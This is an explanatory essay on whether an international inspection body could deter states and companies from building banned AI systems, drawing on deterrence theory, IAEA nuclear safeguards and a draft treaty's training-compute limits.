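# Bans on dangerous AI systems: whether an international body could deter their development

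## What it takes to deter someone from building an AI system

An international ban on dangerous AI is an agreement among states that nobody may build AI systems beyond some limit. The limit could be set at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, or well below it. To monitor compliance, the states could set up a body that inspects computing facilities, audits developers and certifies permitted systems, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

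An international body that banned dangerous AI systems would have inspectors and auditors but no army, and no higher authority behind it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis starts from the fact that the world has no sovereign to make and enforce international law, so even states content with things as they are find it hard to reach goals they share. If nobody can physically stop a government or company from building a system, a ban works only if the would-be builder considers the likely consequences and chooses not to build it.

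In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling used jail to explain the difference between restraining people and deterring them. If jail is meant to keep criminals off the streets, it succeeds by holding many of them, but if it is meant as a threat, it succeeds when few people ever have to go there. Its success as a threat depends on what would-be criminals understand about the consequences. A deterrence-style ban is also a threat, so a long record of penalties would suggest it was failing. For the ban to deter builders, they have to know which act brings the penalty and believe that they can avoid it by holding back.

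### Punishment, denial and assurance

Strategists divide deterrence into two kinds, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on military strategy, credits to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as cutting a country's banks off from the dollar if it builds the system. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a government may decide against a project because inspectors would probably find it and shut it down before it finished, wasting the money. Denial counts as deterrence only when a government holds back because it expects to fail, so a government that cannot build the system because it has no chips is not being deterred.

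Punishment and denial both depend on assurance, the promise that those who comply will be neither penalized nor beaten by a rival who cheated. The builder has to believe that promise. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* points out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops.

That promise is hard to make convincingly. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an "assurance dilemma": when a coercer makes its threat more believable, it makes its promise of restraint less believable. The introduction to Pauly's later book, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives reasons why a target may expect punishment even after giving in. The target often faces several demands at once, so yielding on one leaves the others unmet. It may face several coercers, and satisfying one does not restrain the others. A concession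 can also reveal things the coercer did not know, which invites new demands.

The same problems apply to AI. A government that opens its data centres to inspectors may still face export controls because of a trade dispute. It may also still fear a hostile neighbour that never joined the agreement, and it will have shown outsiders exactly what it owns. To address these causes, Pauly recommends attaching each penalty to one demand, keeping control over allies who might impose their own punishments, and telling the target what the coercer already knows. For a ban, the first remedy would mean AI sanctions that end when the AI breach ends, even if the parties still have other disputes.

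### What makes a threat credible

A threatened penalty deters only if the target believes the threat is real. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. Enforcing an AI ban resembles the French case, because the states that impose the penalty lose trade and risk retaliation over a breach that may not yet have hurt anyone. Schelling also noted that a penalty can deter even if it hurts the enforcer more than it hurts the target. A truck driver will stop for a pedestrian who steps into the road, even though the pedestrian stands to lose far more.

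Schelling's main answer to how a threat becomes credible was to give up one's own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an advancing enemy has to plan for a fight. In his account, deterrence usually fails because someone spots a way out that the threatening government neglected to close. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), lists giving up options as one of three routes to credibility, along with changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Treaty members could give up options by agreeing that sanctions begin by default once inspectors confirm a breach. If they must first meet to discuss whether to do anything, they still have a way out, and a would-be builder can count on that.

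Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. The deterring side can set out what will trigger punishment and wait, but compellence needs a deadline, and often the punishment has to begin before the target acts and continue until it does. Telling someone to stop what they are already doing is much like compellence. So a ban is easier to enforce by threat if it takes effect before anyone has begun the forbidden work than if it orders a running project to halt.

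Threats between states have a poor record. *When Do Threats Work?* reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that the stronger side in general has achieved its compellent aims in only 36 percent of cases. These figures probably understate how well deterrence works, because a threat that keeps someone from starting leaves no incident to count.

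### The deterrence inequality

A simple model shows how much enforcement a ban needs. Let G be the value the builder places on the gain from a breach, and S the penalty, measured on the same scale. Let p be the chance that a breach is detected in time, and q the chance that detection leads to a penalty. The chance that a breach ends in a penalty is then pq.

Suppose that a builder who is found in time and penalised also loses the gain, because the penalty includes closing the project. With probability pq the builder pays S and has nothing to show for it. With probability 1 − pq the builder keeps G. On average, breaking the rule is worth

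(1 − pq)G − pqS

and it pays whenever this is above zero. Rearranging, deterrence requires

S/G > (1 − pq)/pq.

If the probability of detection (p) and the probability that members act on it (q) are both 0.5, the builder escapes punishment three times in four, so the penalty has to exceed 3 times the gain. If p is 0.9 but q is only 0.2, the required penalty rises to about 4.6 times the gain, because excellent inspections cannot make up for members' failure to act on the findings. If both are 0.9, a penalty of about 0.23 times the gain is enough.

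The required penalty depends on the assumption that a punished builder loses the gain. If the project's owners absorb the sanctions and carry on, the builder keeps G in every case and the average value becomes G − pqS. Deterrence then requires S/G above 1/pq. That is exactly 1 more than before, whatever p and q are, because the penalty must also cancel the gain that a punished builder now keeps. Economists of crime have used both versions. Gary Becker's original model lets a convicted offender keep the proceeds, while Brown and Reynolds took them away in a 1973 revision (Eide 1997, *Economics of Criminal Behavior*).

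Deterrence is easier if inspectors can halt a project as soon as they find it, before anyone rules on a penalty. The builder then keeps the gain only if the project goes undetected, and the required ratio falls to (1 − p)/pq.

| p | q | S/G needed if the project survives | S/G needed if the penalty ends the project | S/G needed if detection alone ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
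| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The middle row, where detection is good but political will is weak, changes most. There, a power to halt the work at once cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by a factor of eight, because it can stop a developer from finishing the system, which punishment cannot do.

The p and q in these formulas are the builder's own estimates; Eide calls the chance of conviction a subjective probability. A detection method therefore does not deter builders who have never heard of it or do not believe it works, but it can still help to stop a project once it has begun.

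### Certainty against severity

In theory, a low chance of being caught and a huge penalty can deter as well as a high chance and a mild one. Becker (1974) showed in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let the probability of conviction fall almost to zero and raise the punishment to match, because police and courts cost money. An AI ban cannot rely on this approach. With p and q both at 0.1, the inequality requires a penalty of 99 times the gain, and nobody can impose that on a large company, let alone a major power. Because S has a ceiling, most of the improvement in deterrence has to come from raising p and q.

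The inequality also implies that making a penalty more certain deters more than making it more severe by the same percentage. The average value of a breach is G − pq(G + S). Raising pq by one percent lowers that value by one percent of pq(G + S), while raising S by one percent lowers it by only one percent of pqS. Certainty therefore has a third more effect than severity when the penalty is 3 times the gain, and more than five times the effect when the penalty is 0.23 times the gain. In Becker's version, where the offender keeps the proceeds, certainty has the larger effect only on people who enjoy risk.

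Criminology offers similar evidence. *Deterrence*, a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found little sign that longer sentences deter crime. Extra prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia had no visible effect, and neither did the jump to adult penalties at age 18 in Florida. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, lowered arrests among those at risk of that sentence by about 20 percent, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. The evidence that policing deters crime was stronger. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible police, changed less.

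Nagin attributes most of this effect to police acting as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from committing crimes, and much less to detectives who solve them afterwards. By analogy, inspectors stationed at large data centres should deter more than investigators who arrive later, though nobody has tested this for AI.

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is a chain of probabilities (arrest, then prosecution, then conviction, then sentence) and that the evidence concerns almost only arrest. It therefore supports raising p in the inequality but offers very little about q. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to deterrence. Nagin says the research he reviews does not address policies that mandate prison after an arrest.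 The designer of an international ban should still pay attention to q, because courts in the countries studied punish a good share of the people brought before them, whereas q for a powerful state might be close to zero, far outside anything the studies cover. There has to be some consequence, but Nagin concludes that it need only be "sufficiently costly", citing an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people pay overdue fines.

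The effect of a punishment's speed is less clear. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity, while Nagin thinks its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with. Speed matters more clearly for AI, because a penalty that comes after the system is running may come too late to take the gain away.

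The findings about crime probably apply to states in direction, but not in size. Threats by much stronger countries have a low success rate, which suggests that severity alone does not decide the outcome between governments either. But studies of crime cover thousands of offenders under one legal system, while an AI ban would face a handful of builders, each a special case. Nagin's explanations for why arrest deters include the shame and lost standing it brings, whatever the court decides. A government caught cheating may suffer something similar, or its own public may approve.

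### Two builders outside the model

Some builders would not weigh G against S in this way, such as a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines this belief, which lies behind many calls to hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If G is world domination, no available S is several times larger. A builder who wins may also be able to prevent anyone from imposing the penalty, which would reduce q to zero. Only denial can still deter such a builder, because it lowers the chance of winning.

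Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this belief is overstated, and they use a small table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters, to show how much it affects the choice to race. In the racers' view, two states that both hold back get 3 each, a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, and two racers get 2 each. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Once the risks of a race and the doubt that victory brings domination are included, the lone racer's payoff drops to 3 and two racers get 1 each. A state that trusts its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps reacting even to small deviations, and that few concrete proposals for it exist.

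The opposite case is a builder who believes that the system would destroy whoever made it. For this builder, G is negative, and the inequality holds without any penalty. The only remaining reason to build is the fear that someone else will do it anyway, and less carefully. Threats don't reduce that fear and can increase it. Schelling described the same mechanism in surprise attacks, where an enemy who thinks we are about to strike regardless has more reason to strike, and to do it sooner. This builder needs assurance, through checks that let it see for itself that its rivals are holding back.

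Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these beliefs a government holds, and its ministers may well disagree among themselves. A ban designed only for frightened governments would fail to deter ambitious ones, but heavy threats meant to stop the ambitious ones could push frightened governments into building the banned system.

### Three kinds of builder

Deterrence depends as much on who the builder is as on what they believe. The easiest builder to deter is a company under a cooperating government. The state can search its premises, revoke its licences and imprison its directors, and the company cannot retaliate with tariffs or missiles. Here p and q could conceivably be near 0.9, and the criminological evidence applies more directly than it does to any other builder. The risk is that the government may come to see the company as a national asset and ignore its violations, so the international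 body would mostly need to check that the government is enforcing the ban.

A member state's secret project is harder to deter. Inspectors have a right of entry because the state has accepted inspections, but the state controls the territory, the records and the staff. *The rival AI deployment problem*, an essay on how states might respond to a rival's advanced AI, notes that Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, and warns that an AI project could hide in data centres that run many other systems. If p is 0.5, and the probability that other members will punish a trading partner is also 0.5, the penalty has to be at least 3 times the gain.

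A state outside the agreement is not bound by the ban or required to accept inspections. It may not try to hide its project, so the case with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 is the closest fit. According to the same essay, sanctions work less well against richer and more powerful targets, and are more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it. If the project is already under way, the threat must also compel the state to stop, which requires deadlines and sustained pressure. Members can try to deny the state chips or threaten sabotage. They can also offer it membership, which may matter more than either to a state that builds mainly because it fears being left behind, since only members can see what the others are doing.

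## How nuclear inspections are meant to deter, and how far AI resembles the nuclear case

The closest existing model for policing a ban on dangerous AI is the system for monitoring civilian nuclear power, which rests on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. To show that they are keeping this promise, the states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which the IAEA accounts for, monitors and inspects their nuclear material.

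States without nuclear weapons place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards, while nuclear powers only offer a list of facilities, from which the IAEA picks some to inspect. An AI ban could not copy this unequal arrangement, because the states most able to build the banned systems are the ones that most need inspecting.

The IAEA inspects and reports, and leaves punishment to others. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, in which inspectors report their findings to a Board of Governors made up of 35 states, 13 of which hold their seats because they have advanced nuclear technology. If the Board believes that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. Member states then have to carry out the sanctions themselves.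 In the deterrence inequality, the IAEA affects detection (p), while governments decide whether a penalty follows (q).

Article III of the NPT requires states to follow safeguards, so a state that breaks its safeguards agreement also breaks the treaty. For this reason, Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls it misleading to argue, as some observers do, that the IAEA has a mandate to verify only the safeguards agreements and not the NPT itself. An AI ban could likewise require states to comply with inspections, so that obstructing inspectors would itself breach the ban, whatever the state was hiding.

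### How much material, and how soon

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, says that safeguards aim to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and to deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection". An article in the IAEA Bulletin explains that the words "purposes unknown" are important in practice because they mean inspectors do not have to work out what the missing material is for. A similar rule would be even more useful for AI, because it is much easier to prove that a thousand chips are missing than to prove what somebody meant to train on them.

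In 1977 a group of technical advisers proposed numbers to define "significant" and "timely", which the IAEA accepted as provisional guidelines. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process and assembled everything else. The timeliness goal, which is based on the conversion time, is how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

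The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary*, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. These goals can be longer for states where the agency has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

| Declared material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
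| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a state declares 80 kg of plutonium, stored as oxide in 40 cans that each hold 2 kg. To get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg, it has to take four cans, perhaps leaving dummies in their place. Converting the oxide for use in a weapon would take one to three weeks, and the goal is to detect a diversion within a month, so inspectors visit monthly.

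How many cans they measure on each visit depends on the detection probability they are planning for. The glossary gives 20, 50 and 90 percent as the common levels. If inspectors pick n cans at random, the chance that they miss all four dummies is

C(40 − n, 4) / C(40, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a 20 percent chance of picking at least one dummy they need to measure 3 cans, for 50 percent they need 7, and for 90 percent they need 17. This assumes that their instruments always recognise a dummy. If the instruments recognise only 80 percent of them, measuring 17 cans exposes the diversion about 82 percent of the time.

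The result depends heavily on how much material counts as a significant quantity. Cochran argues that the official figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, since a skilled designer could make a small bomb from 1 kg of plutonium. If that is right, emptying one can would provide enough material for a bomb, and inspectors would have to measure 36 of the 40 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding the empty one.

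Inspectors also have to limit false alarms. The glossary gives a usual false-alarm rate of around 1 percent for its statistical tests, so a thousand tests on honest states would produce about ten apparent losses that somebody has to investigate. If a body accuses innocent members too often, members can be less sure that complying will protect them from punishment.

The p in the deterrence inequality counts only detection in time, so a 90 percent chance of detection doesn't mean that p is 90 percent. A state that empties its four cans the day after an inspection has almost a month before the next one, and may need only a week or two. Cochran criticizes the one-month goal for this reason, noting that Los Alamos probably took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Even with an immediate alarm, Cochran adds, the IAEA's staff would have too little time to report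 to the Board, and the Board to the Security Council.

Surprise visits improve the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors still come once a month on average, but on random days, regardless of when they last came. A conversion that takes two weeks then has about a 37 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, and about a 34 percent chance of being discovered if each visit is 90 percent effective. That is far below 90 percent, but much better than a fixed timetable, which gives almost no protection against somebody who knows it. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plutonium facility, but its agreements let it make some routine visits without notice.

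All these calculations assume that there are enough inspectors and that they can get access to sites. Cochran reports that inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because resources are tight and member states resist them. By June 2026, inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium, according to an IAEA Board resolution (2026).

### Does it deter?

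The IAEA's glossary calls the level of deterrence from its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable", though the agency expects deterrence to grow as detection improves. An older IAEA guide to safeguards describes deterrence as relevant in very few cases, if any. It puts more weight on assuring states that others are complying, because distrust between states can itself be a reason to want nuclear weapons. Member states seem to have moved in the same direction. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) found that many of them stressed assurance over deterrence. A government that would build a banned AI system only out of fear of its rivals would also need this assurance.

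Outsiders disagree about how well IAEA safeguards have worked. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, call them extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?*, sees little evidence that the agency has prevented diversion in time. In the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the agency appeared to formally meet its timeliness goals while the work went on. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the goals apply to material a state has declared, and a state can leave that material untouched while it builds a bomb programme elsewhere.

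### Why checking declared sites was not enough

The original agreements formally covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors on a routine visit could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities and look at the records kept there. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first, and access generally depended on the state's agreement.

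The weakness became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly close to the research sites that the IAEA was inspecting (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). In March 1995 the IAEA's Board reiterated that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). Inspectors can check correctness by counting the items a state has declared, but checking completeness is much harder because they have to look for items it has not declared.

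In 1997 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the Model Additional Protocol to give the agency the additional legal power it needed. A state that adopts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. The protocol also gives inspectors access to undeclared locations and more authority to investigate inconsistencies, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

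The IAEA looks for gaps by listing every technically plausible route to one significant quantity. One route might be to divert used fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium without declaring it, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. Analysts list these routes without judging whether the state wants a bomb. They then compare what the state has reported with what inspectors have found and with outside information such as satellite images and trade records. In 2025 this work involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

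If everything is consistent, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency reaches this conclusion slowly. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had the Additional Protocol in force, and only 75 had received the broader conclusion, according to the IAEA. The number was still 75 in June 2026, with 63 other states under evaluation, according to a European Union statement to the agency's Board.

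States that get the broader conclusion can have lighter inspections at some of their facilities, which rewards openness. An AI body could offer the same incentive. But it should not start with access only to declared data centres and plan to ask for more later. The nuclear system took decades to move from inspecting declared sites to wider access, and many states still have not agreed to it.

### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

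The IAEA was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had both proposed a similar agency for AI by June 2023. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" has never had one fixed meaning. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the usual version as a body that sets and monitors safety standards and spreads the benefits of AI. The version closest to a ban would confine work on superintelligence to one secure international laboratory and prohibit it everywhere else, so inspectors would have to find any unauthorised project.

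Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison on technical grounds. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that are hard to produce and leave measurable traces, so controlling the materials controls the weapons. They argue that AI is essentially software with many uses, and that it is difficult or impossible to contain because it is intangible and increasingly open-source. They conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work. They prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products, together with an international scientific body like the one on climate change.

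The usual reply is that inspectors would monitor the hardware. Wasil describes proposals for an agency that would track advanced chips and check that their owners use them safely, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Afina and Lewis concede part of this, noting that training AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers.

The reply works for a ban on very large training runs, which need a lot of equipment in one place or a few connected places. It doesn't work for a model that somebody has already trained and released, or for a dangerous system that needs little computing power. The nuclear model is therefore more useful for stopping people from making a banned system than from having one.

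### Comparing uranium with chips

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. A handful of firms design the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Large AI projects are also harder to hide than enrichment plants. Cochran quotes estimates by Marvin Miller that a modern centrifuge plant making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. The same power would run about 140 Nvidia H100 chips, at 700 watts each and not counting cooling. Developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

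Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, which often comes as liquid, gas or powder and can never be measured exactly. Cochran gives the example of a plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. Ordinary error will put its records off by half to one significant quantity annually, and the largest plants handle about ten times as much fuel. An inspector therefore cannot easily tell a small theft from a bad measurement. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector can check whether each one is present.

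It is much harder to tell what a chip has been used for than what an enrichment plant has been used for. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Since 1995 they have also been able to swipe surfaces for stray particles that reveal whether a plant has ever enriched uranium further than its operator declared. A chip that has trained a banned model looks just like one that has run a shopping website, so unless somebody recorded the work at the time, inspectors may find no evidence of it afterwards.

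Cochran lists three ways a state could cheat with centrifuges, and each has a counterpart in AI. The state could secretly misuse a declared plant, build a hidden one, or openly seize a declared plant and convert it. With AI, it could secretly carry out a banned training run in an inspected data centre, build an undeclared data centre, or expel the inspectors and use the chips as it likes. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what the chips are being used for, so an inventory alone would do little about the misuse of a declared site.

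AI has no fixed equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's figures are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary, and even critics such as Cochran, who think the figures are too high, are arguing about a limit set by physics. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls as researchers find better algorithms, so a limit that was strict when a treaty began could become loose within a few years.

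A developer can also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, whereas a state with half a significant quantity of nuclear material cannot get a bomb by waiting. If a banned training run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, 25,000 chips could finish it in about a year. Limiting the size of a data centre would therefore not be enough, and inspectors have to track the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

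On the other hand, a long training run gives inspectors several chances to detect it. A 90-day run spans three monthly visits, and if each visit has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one does is 87.5 percent. The plutonium in the earlier example could be in a bomb before the first visit. This advantage shrinks if a developer starts from a permitted model just below the limit, because only the last stretch of training remains. Similarly, starting from plutonium metal rather than used fuel cuts the time needed to make a bomb from months to days.

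### What people can copy

The nuclear comparison is weakest for model weights, the numbers that a system learns during training and that determine its behaviour. Stealing enough plutonium for one bomb allows a thief to make only one, but someone who copies the weights of a banned model can make as many further copies as they can store, and running each copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. An inventory would show nothing missing, because the owner still has the weights. Recovering stolen plutonium undoes the theft, but no inspector can confirm that every copy of a file is gone. Prevention therefore has to come earlier than in the nuclear case, before training finishes.

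Algorithms pose a similar problem, with a partial precedent in the nuclear case. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs abroad, but its customers still had to build the machines and enrich the uranium. A better training algorithm also needs hardware to be useful, but it reduces how much hardware the next builder needs, which weakens the one control that inspectors have.

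AI also has far wider civilian use than nuclear technology. Companies in nearly every industry use advanced chips, so inspections would affect many businesses that have no interest in superintelligence, as well as their customers' data. The nuclear industry has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out an approach to inspecting centrifuge plants that protects the operators' designs while giving inspectors short-notice access to the halls where the machines run. There they can look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. Data centre operators could negotiate similar limits, but inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing, which would bring them closer to the secrets being protected.

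### Which inspection tools carry over

The IAEA uses many separate tools, so asking whether the nuclear model "works" for AI may be too broad. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools, considering technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and how soon it could start. It discusses three of them in detail.

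The highest rating went to a public database of open information about AI, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use. Twice a day, software adds news, research papers and commercial announcements to the IAEA's database, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. An independent research group could build an AI version without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers got a medium rating. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and if they chose to, they could also disclose their participation in audits or records of misuse.

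Nuclear facilities have to send the IAEA an itemised list of their material. Data centres could similarly submit a confidential inventory of their chips, servers and networking equipment, but Krawec gives this measure the lowest rating because it requires a central body with the power to demand the inventory.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce now. Ranking the tools by how much they would help enforce a ban would nearly reverse the order. A government hiding a banned project would not report it voluntarily and would try to keep it out of the news. The inventory would force that government to either declare its chips or lie about them, and inspectors could detect a lie. The main reason for the inventory's low rating disappears once states have agreed to create an inspectorate.

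### Five agreements compared

Wasil and colleagues studied four arrangements besides the IAEA: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Their first lesson is that verification is essential, which is clearest from comparing the chemical and biological treaties. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The biological treaty has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it.

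The cases are too few and too different to show how much inspectors deter violations. Syria used chemical weapons despite international inspections. The START treaties had some of the most intrusive checks ever agreed, including inspectors who stayed at certain sites around the clock. Evidence on policing suggests that this kind of constant presence should deter best. New START dropped it, possibly because of its cost and because the two sides trusted each other more. Russia then halted inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in the treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspections can show each side what the other is doing, but they last only as long as both sides want the agreement.

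The study also found that states weigh openness against secrecy. The United States rejected a proposed verification method for the biological weapons treaty because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI developers could raise the same objection at least as strongly. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more intrusion if they think the danger is greater.

Agreements also attract members by sharing benefits. The IAEA helps states use nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. An AI body could similarly offer access to safe systems, but its offer would be weaker than the NPT's was. In 1968 a country that wanted a reactor usually needed help from one of a few governments. Companies now sell AI services around the world, so membership would have to provide something that a government cannot simply buy, such as a secure supply of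 advanced chips.

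## Deciding what is forbidden

If a treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, developers would not know where to stop. The word already has other uses. For example, President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

A more careful definition helps only a little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed draft of a ban, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, and a positive result would come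 too late.

A ban therefore has to prohibit something that inspectors can observe earlier. It could limit training compute, the abilities a model shows in tests, certain kinds of research, or conduct such as letting AI systems develop their successors. The draft adds a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Like the IAEA's phrase "for purposes unknown", this means inspectors don't have to prove intent.

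### A limit on training compute

Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They settle on compute as a substitute, with these limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
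|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would exceed the chip limit by accident.

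The limit of 10^24 FLOP was low even when the draft came out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, since nobody can recall weights already public, but they could not train them much further. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

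Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting with a low limit on training. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. A low limit also leaves a margin in case better algorithms reduce the training needed. And it has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive checks.

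A low limit also helps deterrence, because a project that inspectors catch just above 10^24 FLOP is probably still far from dangerous, which leaves time to stop it. But a low limit also gives many more builders a reason to cheat, including companies that only want a better product.

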